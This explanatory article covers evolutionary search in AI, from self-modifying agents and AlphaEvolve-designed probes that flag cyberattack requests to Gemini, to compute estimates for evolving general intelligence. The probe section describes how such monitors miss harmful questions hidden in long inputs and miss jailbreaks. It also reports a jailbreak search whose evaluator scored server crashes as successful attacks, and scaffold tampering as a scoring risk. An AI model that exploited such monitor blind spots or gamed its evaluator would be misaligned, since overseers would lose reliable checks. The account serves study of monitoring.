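### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, make the self-modification procedure editable too and have improved performance in more than one field.

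The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two more systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify based on the results of all their descendants. The Avida and replay experiments are a good reason to look beyond an agent's own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while it works on a task, so it doesn't need a long search beforehand.

### Monitors for Gemini

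Google has also used evolution on a much smaller network that works alongside a language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every request is expensive. A probe adds very little cost because it is a small classifier that reads the numbers Gemini calculates internally while processing the request.

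Probes trained on short requests often failed on very long ones. The basic design, an attention probe, gives each part of the request a score and takes a weighted average. If someone hides one harmful question in hundreds of thousands of words of harmless code, the average hardly changes. Training on long requests would have solved this but made training 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the attention probe as a starting program, and it generated and tested about 2,500 designs. Gradient descent trained the weights of each one. They estimate that the search closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible probe. Both evolved designs that they examined closely used a version of an idea the researchers also had, which was to use the highest-scoring part of the request instead of the average.

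| | Attention probe | Evolved probe | Researchers' chosen probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall test error | 3.53% | 2.53% | 2.64% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.88% | 4.76% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 35.91% | 32.05% | 26.25% |
| Harmless long requests flagged | 0.0% | 1.72% | 1.23% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.40% | 11.28% | 2.41% |

The overall error counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. On this measure, the evolved probe and the researchers' probe were statistically indistinguishable.

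The last two rows show that selection did not protect abilities that the score left out. Kramár and colleagues excluded jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless long requests from the score that AlphaEvolve optimised, and the evolved probe did worse than its starting point on both.

The team also used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompt that generates jailbreaks for testing. In early runs, it sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing reply as a successful attack. In the probe search, some of the early progress was probably luck, because a design's score depends partly on its random starting weights. The team reduced this problem by training each design several times.

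They recommend the method for problems where one number or a few can measure success. They advise starting with a short run, checking the results on measures that the search does not optimise, and correcting the evaluator before running a longer search. They also warn that building and correcting the evaluator takes a lot of work. The search doesn't seem to have been essential here, since the researchers found an equally good probe themselves, but it would be more valuable to a team without their expertise.

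### Coding agents without evolution

Language models already do a lot of AI development without a population or an archive. A person describes a task, and an agent writes the code, runs it, reads the errors and revises its work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026.

The company reported this figure about its own product, and it measures the amount of code, which can be a poor guide to how much of the thinking Claude did. Still, someone normally has to approve code before it is merged, and no recorded example of evolved AI software comes close to this scale. For most programming, making one good attempt and correcting it takes less work than testing dozens of variants.

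Better models may also reduce the need for evolved scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds for current coding benchmarks have become simpler as models have improved, but expect harder tasks to keep needing elaborate ones. An evolutionary loop is more useful when the best possible result is worth many attempts and a computer can measure small improvements, as with a kernel that runs on thousands of chips.

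### The evaluator each part would need

| Part | What one evaluation involves | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-level code | Compare its output with the old code's and time both | Errors on rare inputs |
| Learning algorithm or network design | Train a small network and test it on new data | The winner fails at full size |
| Weights, in fine-tuning | Mark the model's answers to a batch of questions | The questions leave out other abilities |
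| Scaffold | Run the agent on dozens of tasks | Lucky scores and tampering |

Low-level code is the easiest part of an AI system to evolve, because the old version's output shows what the right answer is. Learning algorithms are harder to evolve. In the search that led to Lion, evaluating a program on a small task took up to 20 minutes on one chip, but the real tasks could be more than 10,000 times as large. Scores on the small tasks often kept rising after results on larger ones had begun to fall, so Chen and colleagues tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks before choosing a winner. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. Scoring every candidate on tasks 10,000 times as large would have taken about 30 million chip-days, or 82,000 years on one chip.

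Money is the main limit on evolving scaffolds. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350. At that price, testing 300,000 candidates, as one PushGP run did for the Fuel Cost problem, would cost $105 million. Evolution can produce a scaffold only if most of the candidates are worth testing, which requires a language model to propose them. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with a smaller model cost only $5, so cheaper models and shorter tasks would allow much longer searches.

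Searching over several parts at once would require an even more expensive evaluator. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions of their system could rewrite the script that trains the underlying language model. Each candidate would then need a training run before its $350 test could begin.

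## Estimates of the computing power needed to evolve general intelligence

Researchers have evolved parts of AI systems, but only natural selection has ever evolved a general intelligence from scratch. It did so without any understanding of how minds work, and several philosophers and technologists have argued that enough computation could do the same again. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into steps, roughly as follows:

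1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to run genetic algorithms with as much selection as there was in our evolutionary past.
4. Genetic algorithms will therefore produce human-level intelligence before long.

The first step is well established. The second depends on whether Earth was typical or extraordinarily lucky, and the third depends on how much computation would be needed, which people have tried to estimate.

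Shulman and Bostrom also describe a looser version of the argument, in which engineers can use any method. If blind evolution could solve the problem, clever engineers probably can too. This version needs no estimate of computing power, but it assumes that engineers are good at finding new tricks, which needs separate evidence. Someone confident enough in engineers would not need the argument from evolution.

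### Counting the computation in animal brains

In nature, one evaluation is an animal's life, so the usual estimate is the cost of simulating every nervous system that natural selection tested.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate. She wanted to know how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train an AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. For evolution, she reasoned like this:

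1. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. Most animals are tiny. About 10²¹ nematodes, a kind of small worm, are alive at any time.
3. One well-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so its nervous system might do the equivalent of 10,000 arithmetic operations per second.
4. All nematodes together then do about 10²⁵ operations per second.
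5. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to about 10⁴¹ operations.

Larger animals hardly change the total. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Seven billion people would therefore perform about 7 × 10²⁴ per second, slightly less than the worms, and people did not exist for nearly all of evolutionary history.

Shulman and Bostrom had counted insects instead. The table converts their figures to a total number of operations.

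| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals alive at once | 10¹⁹ insects, then ten times the neurons to include other animals | 10²¹ nematodes |
| Neurons in total | 10²⁵ | Not used |
| Operations per second | 1 to 10¹⁰ per neuron | 10,000 per animal |
| Duration | A billion years | 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Total operations | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁴¹ |

The range for a single neuron is wide because nobody knows how much detail a simulation needs. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate the billion years of evolution in one year. The top of that range follows from their inputs, but their lowest inputs give about 10³⁴ rather than 10³¹.

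Cotra's full estimate is a probability distribution that easily extends a factor of 100,000 above or below her single figure. She writes that she spent less time on the evolution hypothesis than on any of her others.

### The gap to present-day computing

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a single AI training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large.

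| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to close the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-fold | An optimistic round number | 20 |
| 3.6-fold | Recent growth in computing for the largest AI models | 26 |
| 1.4-fold | Ordinary computers around 2012 | 96 |

The middle rate comes from Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), and the slowest from Shulman and Bostrom, who wrote that computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. The results are calculated from the assumed rates and are not forecasts.

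The faster rates almost certainly can't last that long, because they partly reflect companies spending more each year and training for longer. Suppose computing grew fivefold a year for 20 years while hardware improved at the slowest rate in the table. Better hardware would supply a factor of about 1,000, and extra spending would have to supply nearly all of the remaining factor of 2 × 10¹¹. If the first training run cost $100 million, the last would cost more than 100,000 times what the world economy produces in a year.

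Alexander also reports that better methods have made each operation about three times as productive every year. But that rate was measured on gradient-trained models, and there is no particular reason to expect simulated evolution to become more efficient as quickly.

Bostrom restated the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a successful project might be worth $500 billion. He calculated that this would pay for about 10²⁰ operations per second for a year, which was 10 to 20 orders of magnitude too little. He expected 35 years of hardware progress to narrow the gap by only about five orders of magnitude.

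### What the count leaves out

These estimates cover brains but not bodies or surroundings. Natural selection tested animals in a physical world, which a computer would have to simulate. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Nuño Sempere objected that this simulation could take enough computing power to make 10⁴¹ an underestimate.

The computing power needed to simulate the environment depends on how detailed the world has to be. Doubling Cotra's total would leave 10²⁵ operations per second for the environment. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 2 × 10¹² operations per second for each 10-by-10-metre square, roughly what a modest graphics card can do. That might be enough for a world of dog-sized animals. Divided among the nematodes, it is 10,000 operations per second to simulate all the soil, water and other creatures around each worm,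 which is very little. If each worm's surroundings needed 10¹¹ operations per second, the total would rise to 10⁴⁸ operations.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would copy nature. They suggest abstract tests of reasoning and problem-solving, which take far less computing than simulating realistic physics. If realism were necessary, using robots in the real world would not help much, because they would run at ordinary speed and might take millions of years to repeat important developments.

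The estimates also leave out evolution before neurons existed. Cotra acknowledges that simulating the DNA of early animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. The neurons may also need more detail than she allowed. The same well-studied nematode has 302 neurons, and a standard realistic model uses 1.2 million operations per second for each. At that level of detail, her total would be about 4 × 10⁴⁵ operations.

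### Where engineers could save computation

Evolution was also a wasteful way to produce intelligence, because nothing in nature selected for intelligence as such. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection may favour a smaller one in dangerous environments, where few animals live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of the selection was for unrelated traits, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had proved lethal many times before. Cotra adds that population sizes depended on how much food there was, not on how many animals an efficient search would need, and that luck often decided which animals survived.

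An engineer could avoid all of this by scoring candidates directly on tests of intelligence, starting with easy ones. Engineers can also skip whole stages, such as evolving the chemistry that powers a cell, because computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom think such savings could reduce the computing power needed by many orders of magnitude, but say they have no basis for choosing between 5, 10 and 25.

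Reducing Cotra's total by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶, still two billion times the largest run in the comparison. Reducing it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which a laptop could manage in hours. Nobody has evolved a general intelligence with so little computation, so evidently nobody can achieve the largest reductions yet.

The savings also depend on someone designing the tests. One participant in Grace's reading group asked what series of problems would lead a search to general intelligence, and nobody has a good answer. As in Avida, the search would probably need rewards for simpler skills, and someone would have to know which skills to reward. Much simpler fitness functions had loopholes, and tests of intelligence probably would too.

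Cotra's best evidence that people can improve on evolution is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ operations, which by her count equals far less than one second of evolution. If AI training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. But AlphaStar learned from gradients, which provide far more information per evaluation than a score does. Its success is therefore a reason to expect AI trained this way, but not a search by random mutation, to need much less than 10⁴¹ operations.

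### Whether evolution would succeed again

All these figures assume that a second run of evolution would produce intelligence as the first one did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence is poor evidence for this. Even if only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produced intelligent beings, those beings would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, because the other planets would have nobody to observe the failure.

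How much this observer-selection effect matters depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this dispute with a fair coin toss that creates 10 people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. Each person is in a separate numbered room, and you find that you are in one of the first ten.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms; after tails, only 1% are. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.
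- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely before you look at the room number. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption almost removes the objection. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe contains vastly more beings like us, so under this assumption our existence strongly favours that possibility, even if all the other evidence pointed the other way by a trillion trillion to one. Many people will find that too strong a conclusion to reach with almost no look at the biology. The assumption also implies we should be certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided we gave that idea any chance to begin with.

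Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence doesn't help us decide whether general intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. To decide, we need evidence of a kind that the selection effect could not have produced.

### Convergent evolution and hard steps

Animals outside our own line of descent provide some evidence of how hard it is to evolve intelligence. Human observers would find intelligence in their own line however unlikely it was to evolve, but they could have existed without clever octopuses. The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and so do elephants. The step from a primitive nervous system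 to a clever animal was therefore probably not an extraordinary fluke.

This evidence is incomplete for both the earliest and latest steps in the evolution of intelligence. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and the shared ancestor may have had an obscure feature that made later brains possible. Human-level intelligence has also appeared only once, although the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never scale up to human abilities, much as the methods of chess programs did not lead to general intelligence.

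The timing of evolution is a second source of evidence. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, the chance that they finish within a fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, so f is about 0.8. About 21% of such planets would finish as early as Earth did if there were seven steps, but only one in three billion would if there were 100.

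Luck therefore can't have helped our ancestors at hundreds of points. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the model doesn't limit how difficult each step was, because a single step that normally takes a trillion years would produce the same timing as one that takes ten billion.

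The physicist Brandon Carter concluded from the timing of intelligence on Earth that intelligence is probably rare. The typical time it needs to evolve could be almost anything, so it would be a coincidence if that time were close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared on Earth long ago. Carter therefore thought it was probably much longer than a star's lifetime.

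Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-sampling assumption gives the evolutionary argument mixed, perhaps moderate, support. The remaining doubt affects how much computing power a search would need. If one planet in a thousand with primitive nervous systems went on to produce human-level intelligence, the search would take about 1,000 simulated histories, or 10⁴⁴ operations by Cotra's count. Difficulties before the first nervous systems matter less, because engineers can start with simulated neurons.

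### How forecasters use the figure

Cotra never considered evolution the most likely guide to how much computing power advanced AI would need. The table shows the weight she gave each possibility. The medians for the alternatives to evolution come from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*.

| What the cost of training resembles | Median operations | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
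| The computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Training a neural network somewhat larger than a brain | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
| Training a network with as few parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All animal brains throughout evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

Cotra used the estimate for evolution mainly as a loose upper limit, and thought it about 90% likely that this much computation would be enough. The computation needed to simulate the environment and repeat evolutionary history makes the limit less secure than it looks, particularly for anyone who had to evolve the AI.

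Cotra's overall forecast put advanced AI in the 2050s, which Alexander now considers about twenty years too late. He mostly blames her estimate that training methods would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Her estimate of the computing power needed to repeat evolution made little difference to the date, since the highest and lowest possibilities roughly cancelled out. Using only the estimate for a network about the size of a brain, trained on tasks that take hours to days, gives nearly the same date. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo kept Cotra's model but replaced the biological figures with his own estimates of the computing power required.

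Forecasters can also now measure how the performance of gradient-trained models changes with more computing power, which was much harder in 2020. Alexander notes that existing models can already do many tasks that take people hours. The training runs for these models used some 14 orders of magnitude less computing power than Cotra's figure for evolution.
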